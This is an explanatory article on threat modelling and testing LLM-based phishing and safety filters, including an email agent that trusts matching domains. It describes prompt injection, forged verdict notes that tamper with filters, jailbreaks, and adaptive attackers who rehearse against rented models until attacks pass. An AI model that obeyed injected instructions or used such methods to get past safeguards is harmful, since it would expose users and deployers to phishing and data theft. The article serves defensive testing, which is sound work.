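# Testing language model safety and security filters against attackers of differing skill

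## What the filters do and what a threat model states

A filter is a language model or a smaller classifier that allows or blocks content. Companies place filters in front of inboxes, chat assistants and software agents to catch phishing, dangerous requests and documents with hidden commands. Engineers test a filter by sending it attacks mixed with legitimate items and counting its mistakes. The count depends heavily on who wrote the attacks, so a careful tester first writes a threat model, which describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, resources and constraints.

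An email agent is a language model that reads a person's incoming mail and acts on it. When a message contains a link, the agent must either open the link or block it. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tests this decision on 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing. In one run, one of the tested models, GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, was told to compare the domain of the sender's address (the part after the @ sign) with the domain of the link and to treat a match as a sign of legitimacy. It blocked 93.7% of the phishing emails and 3.8% of the legitimate ones. But 73 of the 1,000 phishing emails were infrastructure phishing, in which the sender and link share a domain, as happens when an attacker registers a domain and uses it for both. The agent blocked only 22 of those 73, or 30.1%.

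The agent's quality can't be given as a single figure without specifying the attacker. The agent blocked about 30% of the 73 infrastructure phishing emails and 98.7% of the other 927 phishing emails. Its overall rate of 93.7% is the average of those two rates when infrastructure phishing makes up 7.3% of the attacks. If 500 of the 1,000 phishing emails had been infrastructure phishing, the same model with the same instructions would have scored about 64%. An attacker who knows the rule would send only infrastructure phishing, and a company facing that attacker should expect the agent to block about 30% of the emails, with a margin of ten to twelve points either way because the estimate is based on only 73 emails.

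### Security filters, safety filters and where they sit

The email agent is a security filter, which protects a user or a system from hostile content that comes from outside. A safety filter stops a model's own user from getting dangerous help, such as instructions for a weapon. A phisher cannot see the system they send a message to and may never learn what happened to the message, whereas the user of a chat assistant reads each refusal and can try again immediately.

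Either kind of filter can run before or after the main model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a separate detector labels the input or output as safe or unsafe and a stock refusal replaces whatever it flags. A detector placed before the model checks only the request, while one placed after it can also check the answer and catch a harmful reply to a harmless-looking question. If the model is an agent, though, it may already have acted by the time of that second check. Some deployers have the main model make the judgment itself, as in the email agent. This is simple to build, but the attacker then has only one model to fool.

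Detectors come in several designs. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, compared general-purpose models prompted to act as judges, purpose-built classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard 3, which outputs one label from a fixed list, and JEV, a product of the company TypeSafe AI. JEV returns a probability for each possible answer to a set of questions the developer fixes in advance, and writes no text. It took 0.7 seconds per decision, against 4 to 24 seconds for the prompted models, which matters if the filter must check every request. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, warn that attackers can target separate detectors too, and that a detector may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors.

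The harm an error does depends on whether the filter advises or decides. An advising filter tells a person whether a message looks safe, and the person decides what to do. A deciding filter acts on its own verdict, so Litvak counts every phishing email that the agent misses as a completed attack. Suppose an agent misses 63 phishing emails in 1,000, as GPT-4o-mini did. Acting alone, it opens 63 malicious links. If it only advised, a person would look at those 63 emails, and in the simulations that Litvak cites, roughly 9% to 20% of people fall for phishing, which gives 6 to 13 clicks. This rough estimate is probably too low, because the emails that a model misses may be the more convincing ones, and a verdict of "safe" may lower the reader's guard. False alarms also do more harm when no person reviews them. Someone who sees a mistaken warning on an invoice can overrule it, while an invoice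 that an agent blocks silently may go unpaid.

### What a configuration contains

The deployer is the organisation that puts a model into use. It chooses the model and the configuration, which is everything it sets up around the model.

The system prompt holds the standing instructions that a model receives before any message. In Litvak's test, GPT-4o-mini let through under 1% of phishing emails with a system prompt that put security first, and 97% with one that stressed efficiency. The per-message prompt accompanies each email and states the task to perform on it. To separate the effects of the two prompts, Litvak gave two of Google's Gemini models a neutral and a security-minded version of each, in all four combinations. On average, the security-minded system prompt raised the share of phishing blocked by 32 and 37 percentage points on the two models, while the security-minded per-message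 prompt raised it by 1 and 11. On one model, the security-minded per-message prompt raised the share blocked from 52.8% to 67.4% when the system prompt was neutral, but lowered it from 98.5% to 85.7% when the system prompt already stressed security. A tester therefore cannot measure each prompt on its own and add up the gains.

Many filters return a probability, and a threshold determines the action. Under the policy that Li and colleagues took from JEV's vendor, a request goes to review if its probability of being harmful is at least 0.35, and is blocked if it is at least 0.70. If the deployer raises the upper threshold to 0.80, a request that scored 0.75 goes to review instead of being blocked, although neither the model nor the request has changed.

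Added classifiers are further filters that run alongside the main model, such as a small one that checks only for hidden commands. Tools supply facts that the text of an email cannot, such as a domain's age, whether a site is on a list of known malicious sites, or what a link does when opened on an isolated machine. Litvak found that GPT-4o-mini described an attacker's domain as "established" with little evidence beyond the name and the email around it; a lookup of the registration date would have shown the domain's age. Access rules restrict what the agent may do whatever its verdict, for example by letting it draft replies but not send them, or open links only from approved senders. A ban on sending limits the damage when the model misses a phishing email, but does not make the model better at recognising one.

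### Phishing, prompt injection and jailbreaks

These attacks differ in their attackers and targets. In phishing, an outsider deceives a person with an email that need not contain anything aimed at a model. For example, an email that looks like a parcel company's links to a copy of the company's login page, where the recipient types in a password.

In prompt injection, an outsider plants text in material that a model will read, to make the model do something its user or deployer didn't want. For example, a recipe website might include a line asking any AI system that summarises the page to end with the word "banana", even though the user wanted only a summary.

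In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to get around the restrictions that the developer or deployer placed on the model. For example, a pupil jailbreaks an AI homework tutor by getting it to write a finished essay against its instructions.

Nasr and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection in this way. Vassilev and colleagues use "prompt injection" more broadly, for any attack that exploits the joining of untrusted text to trusted instructions, so by their definition a user can commit one too. They attribute many of these attacks to the fact that a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, which lets an attacker who controls some of the data write instructions into it. One email can combine two of the attacks. For example, a phisher who adds a forged note saying that another service has already cleared the message is both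 deceiving the recipient and tampering with the filter.

Email also has older, mechanical checks on the sender. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets a domain's owner publish which servers may send its mail, and DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) lets the owner attach a cryptographic signature. Passing either check is evidence that the domain authorised the message, but not that the message is honest. M3AAWG's *Sender Policy Framework (SPF)* (2023), a summary from an industry working group, points out that an SPF pass does not validate the content and that a phisher who owns a domain can authorise their own mail.

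### The five parts of a threat model

The goal is the outcome that counts as success for the attacker. Knowledge covers what the attacker knows about the filter, from nothing to the exact wording of its prompt. Access covers what the attacker can send to the filter and what comes back. Resources are money, time, skill, computing power and the number of attempts. Constraints are what the attacker cannot do or must preserve. For example, removing the link from a phishing email would get it past most filters but make it useless to the phisher.

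Two of the tests above, sorted under these headings, assume quite different people:

| Part | Infrastructure phishing, Litvak | Attacks on filters, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The agent opens a malicious link | An item that the filter blocks in its plain form passes once the attacker adds content |
| Knowledge | The filter treats matching domains as reassuring | Usually the filter's exact questions, which the vendor has published |
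| Access | No feedback: the emails are fixed in advance | From the bare verdict up to paid use of the same product for rehearsal |
| Resources | One domain, at about $10 a year, and well-written text | For rehearsal, JEV queries at $0.042 per million input tokens |
| Constraints | No forging of well-known domains that enforce sender authentication | No changes to the filter's questions, criteria or thresholds |

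A threat model can be short. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of resistance to jailbreaks, assumes an attacker who submits a single prompt and sees the response but not the weights (the model's learned parameters), the system prompt or the safety classifiers. It explicitly excludes privileged access, tampering with training, attacks on the surrounding infrastructure, and adaptive attacks over several turns. These exclusions matter as much to a buyer as the score, because a good score is no evidence of how well a system resists a user who rephrases after every refusal.

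Attackers have different levels of access to a filter. An attacker with no feedback sends the attack and learns nothing. One who sees only the verdict can discard the attempts that fail and keep those that pass. A verdict with a score is far more useful. If a change of wording lowers an email's score from 0.90 to 0.85, the email still fails, but the attacker knows that the change helped and can build on it. An attacker with full access to the weights can calculate which changes to the text would shift the verdict. The literature calls full access to the weights white-box and query-only access black-box. Gray-box cases fall in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters.

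An attacker's real level of access may be higher than the deployer intended. An email agent sends the phisher no report, but if it opens a link, the phisher's web server records the visit, which amounts to a verdict. Attackers can also practise elsewhere. Vassilev and colleagues note that attacks developed on models with public weights can carry over to closed ones, and the best-equipped attacker in Li and colleagues' scale buys access to JEV and refines the attack in private. That scale combines knowledge and access. Its middle step adds knowledge of the filter's questions, and its top step adds unlimited practice. Testers do better to record the two separately, since an attacker may know a filter's rule perfectly and never see a verdict.

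Researchers make different assumptions about an attacker's resources. Nasr and colleagues assume a great deal of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. Litvak assumes an attacker who spends ten dollars. Both assumptions are reasonable, but a defence that stops the ten-dollar attacker can fail against the one with more computing power, so which to test against depends on who is likely to attack.

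### The basic rates

Suppose a filter guards the inboxes of five colleagues, and 50 emails arrive, 20 of them phishing and 30 legitimate. The filter blocks 18 of the phishing emails and 3 of the legitimate ones. Its recall, the share of attacks that it blocks, is 18 out of 20, or 90%; the other 10% is the bypass rate. Its false positive rate, the share of legitimate items that it blocks, is 3 out of 30, also 10%. Neither number means much alone, since a filter that blocked all 50 emails would have perfect recall. (How rare phishing is in real mail matters as well, as does the way a tester combines the two rates into one score.)

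The same rates apply to safety filters, which check requests instead of emails. In Li and colleagues' test, JEV blocked or sent to review 27% of the harmless requests, while the prompted models did so for 9% to 17%. Those requests were designed to resemble harmful ones, so the filters would probably flag a smaller share of harmless requests in everyday traffic.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of targets, on which the attacker reaches the goal. It causes confusion because the same results can give several correct rates, depending on the goal and on whether attempts or targets are counted. Suppose an attacker sends 20 phishing emails, four to each of five colleagues, and two get through, each to a different person. If the goal was delivery, the attacker succeeded on 10% of attempts and 40% of targets. If the goal was a password, and one of those two people typed theirs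 in, the rates are 5% and 20%.

Li and colleagues use another denominator, counting only the items that a filter had flagged before the attacker added anything. JEV flagged 62% of phishing emails in their plain form, and a combination of two forged verdicts got 29% of those flagged emails through. Out of 100 phishing emails, 38 passed unaided and about 18 more passed with the forgery, so the overall bypass rate under attack is nearer 56% than 29%, assuming that the forgery did not also make JEV flag emails it had missed.

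## Choosing which attackers to test against

No company can test a filter against every possible attacker, so it has to choose which ones to test against before it writes any test emails. The choice depends on what the filter protects, who would want to get at it, what those people can learn about the filter, how many attempts they get, and what the attack must still do after it gets past the filter. For example, a hypothetical accounting firm with 200 employees has an email agent that reads incoming mail, opens or blocks the links in it, and drafts replies. The agent can look up client records but cannot send mail or make payments.

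### Working through the questions

The list of things to protect should cover everything the agent can reach. At the accounting firm, this means employees' passwords, the money paid on invoices, and the client records. The records are easy to forget because phishers usually want passwords, but an outsider who gained control of the agent could make it copy the records into a draft reply.

Each item on the list attracts different attackers. Criminals who want passwords can send the same email to thousands of companies and need only a few replies. Someone who wants one particular client's tax records is targeting this firm and will put far more work into a single message.

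What these people can learn depends on where the filter sits. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) studied software that watches a company's network traffic for break-ins. They drew an attack tree, a diagram that branches from the attacker's goal into the conditions each route to it requires, and marked the conditions that real attackers would struggle to meet. One was seeing the detector's output. Outsiders see neither its scores nor its decisions, so they can't easily improve an attack through repeated queries. The accounting firm's tree would look different, because a visit to the phisher's page reveals the agent's verdict, and so would a chat assistant's, because the user sees every verdict.

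Testers need to specify the number of live attempts and the number of rehearsals separately. After a failed live phishing email, a blocklist may add the sender's domain, or an employee may warn colleagues. Rehearsing on a rented copy of the same model carries neither risk. With a chat assistant, a failed live attempt carries little more risk than a rehearsal, at least until the provider closes the account.

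An attack must also do more than pass the filter. A phishing email has to get through the sender checks and then fool a person. Apruzzese (2022), in a conference talk on phishing websites, pointed out that a victim who reaches the fake page has not yet given anything away, and that most phishing attacks fail.

Changes that fool a filter can also make an attack less convincing to people. Yuan, Hao and colleagues tested this with 470 participants in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024). Half judged a mix of legitimate and ordinary phishing pages. The other half judged legitimate pages mixed with phishing pages that had got past a detector, some altered by the researchers and some made by real phishers. Three of the four kinds of alteration left the pages about as deceptive as ordinary phishing, but people noticed the fourth, added typos, much more often. They also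 spotted the real phishers' evasive pages more easily than ordinary phishing pages. The participants knew the study was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than people at work would be.

*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) showed 126 participants real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector, without telling them what the study was about. Most of the pages that the detector's owner supplied were poorly made, and participants easily recognised some of those in the study, but a few well-made ones fooled almost everybody, including IT experts. Testers will therefore overstate the danger if they count every evasion as a success, and understate it if they assume that people will catch whatever the filter misses. They can address both problems by checking that each altered test email still has its link, its request and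 a believable reason for both.

An email agent changes this last question slightly. If opening the link is enough to do the harm, as with some malware, the attacker doesn't need to fool a person. But an attacker who wants a password still needs someone to type it in, and the agent's verdict only affects whether the email reaches that person.

These questions work best for security filters. For safety filters, the UK AI Security Institute has its own five-step procedure, which belongs with the tests for misuse.

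### Four attackers who do not form a ladder

For most filters, the answers narrow the choice to one or more of four attackers. The ordinary attacker writes professional phishing messages to deceive people and does not tailor them to the filter. The rule-aware attacker knows or guesses which clue the filter treats as a sign of safety, and includes it. The model-exploiting attacker adds a prompt injection or jailbreak meant to change the model's behaviour. The adaptive attacker revises the attack to suit the defence, usually using feedback from earlier attempts.

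These four attackers do not form a simple scale of skill, and a filter that stops the adaptive attacker may still miss the ordinary one. Litvak tested eleven models and found that, with the domain-matching rule in the system prompt, they blocked an average of 84.6% of other phishing but only 43.1% of infrastructure phishing. With a minimal prompt that lacked the rule, they blocked 54.9% of other phishing and 81.2% of infrastructure phishing. The rule-aware attacker was therefore harder to stop under the first prompt, and the ordinary attacker was harder to stop under the second. A company that tested only the "stronger" of the two could badly misjudge how well its filter stops the other.

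The rule-aware attacker in that test needed about $10 a year for a domain and no technical expertise. A phisher could spend a month on better prose without gaining as much, because prose was not the clue that the prompt told the models to rely on. (The infrastructure emails also avoided urgent language, so the domain was not the only difference. But the models caught most of these same emails when nobody had told them to trust matching domains.)

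Attackers' knowledge, effort and money don't always rise together elsewhere either. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examines a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past detectors whose workings they couldn't see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on what they already knew about phishing. The winners made the least effort if effort is measured in queries, but they may well have made the most if it is measured in time.

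The four types can also combine. An adaptive attacker may begin with no knowledge of the filter and learn only from which emails get through. A model-exploiting attacker may have written a clever injection or copied one from a forum. A threat model should avoid labels such as "advanced" because they hide these differences.

### The worst-case position

Nasr and colleagues argue that a convincing test needs the strongest attacker available, one who adapts to the defence and faces no artificial limit on computing power. They draw on Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. For a filter, this means assuming that the attacker knows the model, the system prompt and any added classifiers.

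One reason to assume that attackers know a defence's design is that designs are hard to keep secret. Vendors publish them, employees talk, and a phisher can guess, without seeing an email agent's prompt, that the agent compares domains. A defence that relies on a secret rule fails once an attacker guesses the rule, and the company may not find out for months.

Nasr and colleagues add a historical reason. For about a decade, researchers have proposed defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model misclassify them, and other researchers have regularly broken these defences with variants of simple, known attacks. Nasr and colleagues see the same mistake among developers of language-model defences, many of whom test against a fixed collection of old jailbreaks or run a general-purpose attack program on a small budget without adjusting it to the defence.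 Low success rates in these tests may show only that the attack was poorly suited to the defence. When the team tuned attacks to twelve published defences, they broke all twelve.

The assumption that attackers have ample computing power is separate from Kerckhoffs's principle, which concerns what the enemy knows. A cipher can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has. Nasr and colleagues accept this, but they distinguish such a cipher from a defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours. Breaking that defence costs money, and the cost will probably fall. They don't always give the attacker full access, and some of their attackers see only the final output.

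The comparison with ciphers fails in one respect, because a filter has no key. Someone who knows everything about a cipher except the key still can't read the message, but someone who knows everything about a filter can run a copy and try emails until one gets through. Since every filter makes mistakes, one eventually will. Hardly any filter could therefore pass a strict worst-case test, which makes the test a poor way to choose between two filters that both fail it. But it does give the accounting firm a good reason not to rely on the agent's verdict alone to prevent payments to phishers.

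### The realist position

Apruzzese and colleagues, from universities and companies including Meta and Norton, start from what attackers have been seen to do. Their paper, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", grew out of a July 2022 research seminar where people from industry repeatedly said that "real attackers guess". Gradients measure how each small change to an input would shift a model's output, and an attacker needs the model's weights to calculate them exactly.

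The group first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing-website detector. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to sort by hand. The vast majority looked different from anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that phishers have used for decades. Yuan and colleagues, who used 28 of these pages in their own study, mention blurry logos and added background patterns.

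This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses more demanding ones. Draganovic and colleagues describe a commercial detector that treats pages with high scores as phishing, passes pages with low scores as harmless, and sends only those in between to a human analyst. If the detector in the 2022 case study worked the same way, the attacks its analysts saw had only partly succeeded. A phisher who computed gradients well would have pushed the score below the lower threshold, and no analyst would have looked at the page. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients and that nobody can prove it yet.

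Another of their case studies concerns Facebook's spam detection, which has four layers. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that depend on sending many queries. Every layer combines machine learning with other techniques, and deep learning is most useful at the last layer, which few events reach. The verdict draws on several layers and is delayed, so an attacker whose post is removed may not know which layer caught it or whether a model was involved. A test that gives the attacker instant answers from the last model alone would provide feedback that no spammer on Facebook gets.

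The group also found that, of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three of those gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's working time. Terms also varied in meaning. For example, a "white-box" attacker knows the training data in one paper the group quotes but not in another.

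The group therefore recommends that researchers consider attackers who target a whole system rather than a single model, define each part of the threat model precisely, and include human effort in cost estimates. It also recommends that they publish their code and work with companies, which hold the systems and the incident data. The group defends protections that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, arguing that such attackers are more common. *Mitigating Adversarial Gray-Box Attacks Against Phishing Detectors* (2022) similarly argues that phishers probably have partial knowledge of the detector, and notes that very simple changes often get their pages past existing detectors.

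Researchers still cite the paper four years later for the claim that real attackers do not use gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites it for network intrusion but does not report a new search for incidents, so the evidence it relies on is four years old.

### What each position gets right

The two sides agree about gradients more than the title of Apruzzese's paper suggests, at least for language models. Nasr and colleagues themselves call gradient-based attacks on these models unreliable, and generally recommend methods that work directly on the text. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out, in reply to the realists, that an attacker can do without gradients by trying many variations and keeping the best. This takes more attempts, but it is still an adaptive attack. In practice, the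 two sides disagree about how many attempts an attacker gets and what the system returns after each one.

The realists have the stronger argument on that question for incoming mail. A phisher who writes to the accounting firm gets a few dozen live attempts at most before someone notices, and learns little from each. The realists are also right that attackers will choose an easy attack that works over a harder one. If a $10 domain gets most emails past the agent, attackers have no reason to spend a week on anything else, so the company should test that attack first.

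Those who favour worst-case testing are right about chat assistants, where users can keep rephrasing a request and patient, adaptive attackers are common. Nasr and colleagues note that people routinely post successful jailbreaks on social media and find new ones in contests, often where automated attacks have failed. Those who favour worst-case testing are also right that general claims require it. A developer who says that a defence stops prompt injection is claiming that it stops attackers who know about it, and attacks that predate it can't test that claim.

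The realists' reasoning may also bring the two positions closer together. They expect attackers to choose the cheapest method, and the price of adapting an attack has changed since 2022. Nasr and colleagues use language models to propose and revise the attack text, while the contest teams of 2021 relied on their own expertise. If an evening of automated rehearsal costs less than a new domain, a phisher who wants to save money will rehearse. Researchers have begun to include this kind of attacker in email tests, for example in *AgentPhishing* (2026), a benchmark of email agents under adaptive attack. However, elShehaby and Matrawy found that continuous retraining can make attacks on intrusion detectors less effective, even when the new training data contains no attacks of that kind. An email agent whose model and prompt stay fixed for a year does not get this benefit.

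A company can combine both positions. It can set the attacker's knowledge by Kerckhoffs's principle, because knowledge leaks and is easy to assume, and set the number of live attempts and the budget by what its likely attackers would find worthwhile. It would then test against an attacker who knows the agent's rule but can't send the agent ten thousand emails.

### What attackers do now

The realists' case studies date from 2021 and 2022, before phishers had easy access to good language models. The figure most often repeated about the change since then is that 82% of phishing emails involve AI. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on phishing written with language models, takes it from a 2025 report by KnowBe4, a company that sells anti-phishing training. The figure deserves caution because KnowBe4 profits when customers worry about phishing. Also, nobody can see directly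 who or what wrote an email, so any such estimate depends on a method for recognising machine-written text, and those methods miss some machine-written emails and wrongly flag some human-written ones.

A test depends little on whether the true share is 40% or 80%, because fluent phishing is now easy to produce. A test set full of spelling mistakes would make the filter look more effective than it is, so Litvak had one of Google's Gemini models write his phishing emails. Chen and colleagues also cite controlled experiments in which people fell for machine-written phishing about as often as for phishing written by humans, and one evaluation in which more than 30% of recipients clicked on targeted emails written by a model. The poorly made pages that Draganovic and colleagues received are not strong evidence that phishing is still crude, since the screenshots date from late 2022, around the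 time ChatGPT appeared.

It is less certain where phishers host their pages. They can register a new domain, as in infrastructure phishing, or use a trusted service such as Google Docs or GitHub Pages. A trusted service gives the link a reputable domain, but usually not the same one as the sender's. Litvak took his links from PhishTank and OpenPhish, two running lists of reported phishing sites, and deliberately favoured pages on trusted services. The link's domain matched the sender's in 7.3% of his phishing emails, but because that figure reflects how he built the test, it can't be used to estimate how often phishers register their own domains.

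A company can get a better estimate from its own email. The accounting firm could take the last 100 phishing emails that employees reported, look up when each link's domain was registered, and note whether the domain matched the sender's. If 30 matched, the true share among reported emails would probably be between about 20% and 40%. This estimate is rough, but it is based on the firm's own attackers. It leaves out the emails that nobody reported, which may be the more skillful ones.

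Prompt injection in real mail is even harder to measure. The incident search by Apruzzese and colleagues came before email agents were common, so the lack of cases in it is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. There are many demonstrations, but these don't show that real attackers use prompt injection. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning, most of them from a list kept by the US research organisation MITRE, and identified what limited the risk from each. Some were the work of academics with no malicious purpose, and others would not have got a real attacker what they wanted. Reports of prompt injection are worth checking for both problems. Evidence from the attackers' side would be more useful, such as a search of live phishing sites for text aimed at models. The section on attackers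 who target the model covers this kind of evidence.

Until better counts exist, the accounting firm has to decide based on possible harm. Its agent reads text from strangers and can open client records. One successful injection could expose a client, and testing for it takes a few days' work, so the firm has good reason to include this attacker even if such emails turn out to be rare.

### A completed threat model for the accounting firm

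The firm rents its model from a vendor that keeps the weights private. The agent's system prompt contains a domain-matching rule. The attempt figures below are assumptions. The firm set the live figures by asking how many suspicious emails its employees would let pass before someone reported them. The adaptive attacker has two rows because the firm tests against one version and excludes the other.

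| Attacker | Goal | Knowledge | Access | Attempts | Constraints | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | An employee types a password into a fake page | Nothing about the filter | Sends mail; sees visits to the page | One email to each of 50 employees | Email must pass the sender checks; email and page must convince a person | Include: needs no knowledge of the firm, and fluent text is cheap |
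| Rule-aware | The same, or an employee pays a false invoice | Guesses that the agent trusts matching domains | Same as the ordinary attacker | 10 emails from one new domain | Must register and set up a domain, at about $10 a year | Include: the rule is easy to guess and cheap to satisfy |
| Model-exploiting | The agent opens a blocked link or copies client records into a draft | Knows that a language model reads the mail | Same, plus any draft that an employee sends on | 10 emails | Added text must not alert an employee who reads the email or the draft | Include: frequency unknown, but the agent can reach client records |
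| Adaptive, with rehearsal | Any of the above | Knows the model and the wording of the system prompt | Rents the same model and sees its answers; live, sees only visits to the page | 1,000 rehearsals, 20 live emails | Each revision must still convince a person; blocked domains need replacing | Include: rehearsal is cheap and the firm rarely changes its prompt |
| Adaptive, with the weights | Any of the above | Everything, including the model's parameters | Runs and analyses a private copy | No limit on rehearsals, 20 live emails | Must first steal the weights from the vendor | Exclude: anyone able to do this has easier ways into a firm of this size |

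The attacker in the last row can be excluded only while the vendor keeps the weights private. If the firm moved to a model with public weights, that attacker would no longer need to steal them, and the firm would have to test against that attacker too. Changing the agent's permissions can matter just as much. Stolen client records can now leave the firm in a draft only if an employee sends it. If the firm let the agent send its own replies, the model-exploiting attacker would no longer have to get anything past a person.

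## Testing against ordinary, professionally written phishing

Because an ordinary attacker does not tailor messages to the filter, a tester can select the emails in advance and test every filter on the same set. The main difficulty is choosing the phishing and legitimate emails, because a poor choice of either can make a weak filter look excellent.

Litvak's PhishNChips benchmark is a good case to examine because he reports its weaknesses in detail. He tested eleven models, each with ten different sets of prompts, on 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails, all synthetic. That produced 220,000 verdicts, each either 1 (proceed with the link) or 0 (block it). Every model ran at temperature 0, which makes a model choose the most likely next word instead of picking at random among the likely ones.

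### Sources of phishing emails

Old public collections are the easiest source of test emails. Chen and colleagues list the Nazario corpus of phishing emails and a set of Nigerian fraud emails among those researchers use. The attacks in these collections are real, but many are too easy for current models. In *AgentPhishing*, six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, read phishing emails from several public collections, some dating from 2005 to 2008, and handled every one safely. A company can't use a test that every model passes to choose between them. The models may also have seen these emails in training, since the collections have been public for years.

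This result is slightly weaker than it sounds, because the benchmark counts a phishing email as detected if the agent reports, archives, ignores or unsubscribes from it. An agent can therefore pass by filing an old scam as junk, without recognising it as phishing.

Clumsy prose explains only part of why old phishing is easy to catch. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) selected old phishing emails that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 had all caught. They then used GPT-4o to rewrite the emails in professional business language without changing the content. Of the 189 usable rewrites, 8 got past GPT-4o, 24 got past Claude Sonnet 4 and none got past Grok-3. But the rewrites kept the old scams' stories and requests, which a phisher today would probably update too.

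Live feeds such as PhishTank and OpenPhish supply links that phishers are using now, but not the emails around them. Litvak gave Gemini 3 Flash each link and a scenario, and had it write the email. He argues that this suits his purpose better than using real emails, because real ones vary uncontrollably in quality and he wanted to change only the prompt. The drawback is that Gemini 3 Flash wrote all 1,000 phishing emails and was also one of the eleven models he tested. It may rate its own prose as unusually plausible or recognise it unusually easily, and nobody can tell which without a second writer. A tester can avoid this by having three or four models write equal shares of the emails and reporting recall separately for each writer.

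The accounting firm could also reuse the 100 phishing emails its employees reported and add 100 synthetic ones on topics its clients write about, such as tax deadlines and missing receipts.

### How convincing the emails should be

In a field trial, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, sent emails to 101 participants in four groups and counted who clicked. The click rate was 12% for generic phishing, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails an AI tool produced without help, and 56% for AI emails that a person had worked on. With about 25 people in a group, the true rate behind a result of 54% could be from about 35% to 72%, so the trial can't establish that the AI equalled the experts. The AI's advantage over generic phishing is too large to be luck, but tailoring probably explains some of it, since the tool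 researched each target before writing.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, with 7,700 participants. The researchers' system used each recipient's email address to find personal information about them. According to Phishing Tackle, a company that sells phishing training, the personalised messages were clicked nearly three times as often as generic ones and cost about three US cents each. At that price, a phisher could write individually to all 200 employees of the accounting firm for about $6. A test of ordinary phishing should therefore include personalised emails, which testers might once have reserved for simulating attacks on executives.

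BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where two of the study's authors work, advises companies to assume that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts. A phishing email sent from a client's hijacked account would pass the sender checks and come from someone the employee knows, so the firm should also include a few of these in the test.

A filter can still catch an email that many people click on. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an earlier version of the study by Heiding and colleagues, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected well over 90% of phishing emails with few false positives, and caught several that people had taken for harmless. Click rates are useful for checking that test emails are realistic, but they can't replace a measured bypass rate.

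Sending phishing to real people also raises ethical problems. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) avoids them by asking participants how suspicious each email looks. One group saw three phishing emails that a model had written, and the other saw three real ones from a collection run by APWG, an industry group. Both groups also saw two harmless emails. The accounting firm could do the same with a dozen colleagues. If they find the synthetic emails much more suspicious than the reported ones, the synthetic emails are too easy.

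### The legitimate half

A filter can always catch more phishing by blocking more mail, so the test also needs legitimate emails to measure how many the filter wrongly blocks. These emails must contain the features that make real mail look suspicious, or a filter that relies on crude shortcuts can still score well.

Litvak's legitimate emails are of eight kinds: service notifications, receipts, shared files, newsletters, mentions by collaborators, meetings, parcel tracking and welcome messages. His rules for writing them banned urgent language, requests to verify something and requests for credentials, but real organisations send emails containing all three. For example, a tax office sends final reminders, and a bank asks customers to confirm payments. A filter that blocked every urgent email would therefore have blocked almost none of the legitimate emails in this set.

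The links are a bigger problem. The sender's domain matches the link's in 98.4% of the legitimate emails and differs in only 16. With the domain-matching prompt, the models blocked those 16 emails 54% of the time, compared with 7.4% for the rest. To measure this on a larger sample, Litvak generated another 100 legitimate emails in which the domains differ, such as messages linking to shared documents or outside meeting tools. GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of them and Grok 4.1 blocked 89%. With the same prompt, their false positive rates on the main set were 3.8% and 1.1%.

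The accounting firm's clients share documents through cloud storage and sign forms through outside services. If 30% of the firm's legitimate emails linked to a domain other than the sender's, GPT-4o-mini would block about 24% of its legitimate mail, which no firm would tolerate. Litvak acknowledges that his low false positive rates hold only for mail like that in his benchmark. The extra 100 emails are synthetic too, so the rate in a real inbox could be quite different from 72%, but the error is large enough to matter.

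He also checked whether the legitimate emails looked authentic. An email passed if at least six of the eleven models let it through with at least one of six general prompts, and 987 of the 1,000 passed. This is weak evidence that the emails are realistic, because one of those prompts discouraged "excessive verification", and models given it let through 55% of the phishing emails on average.

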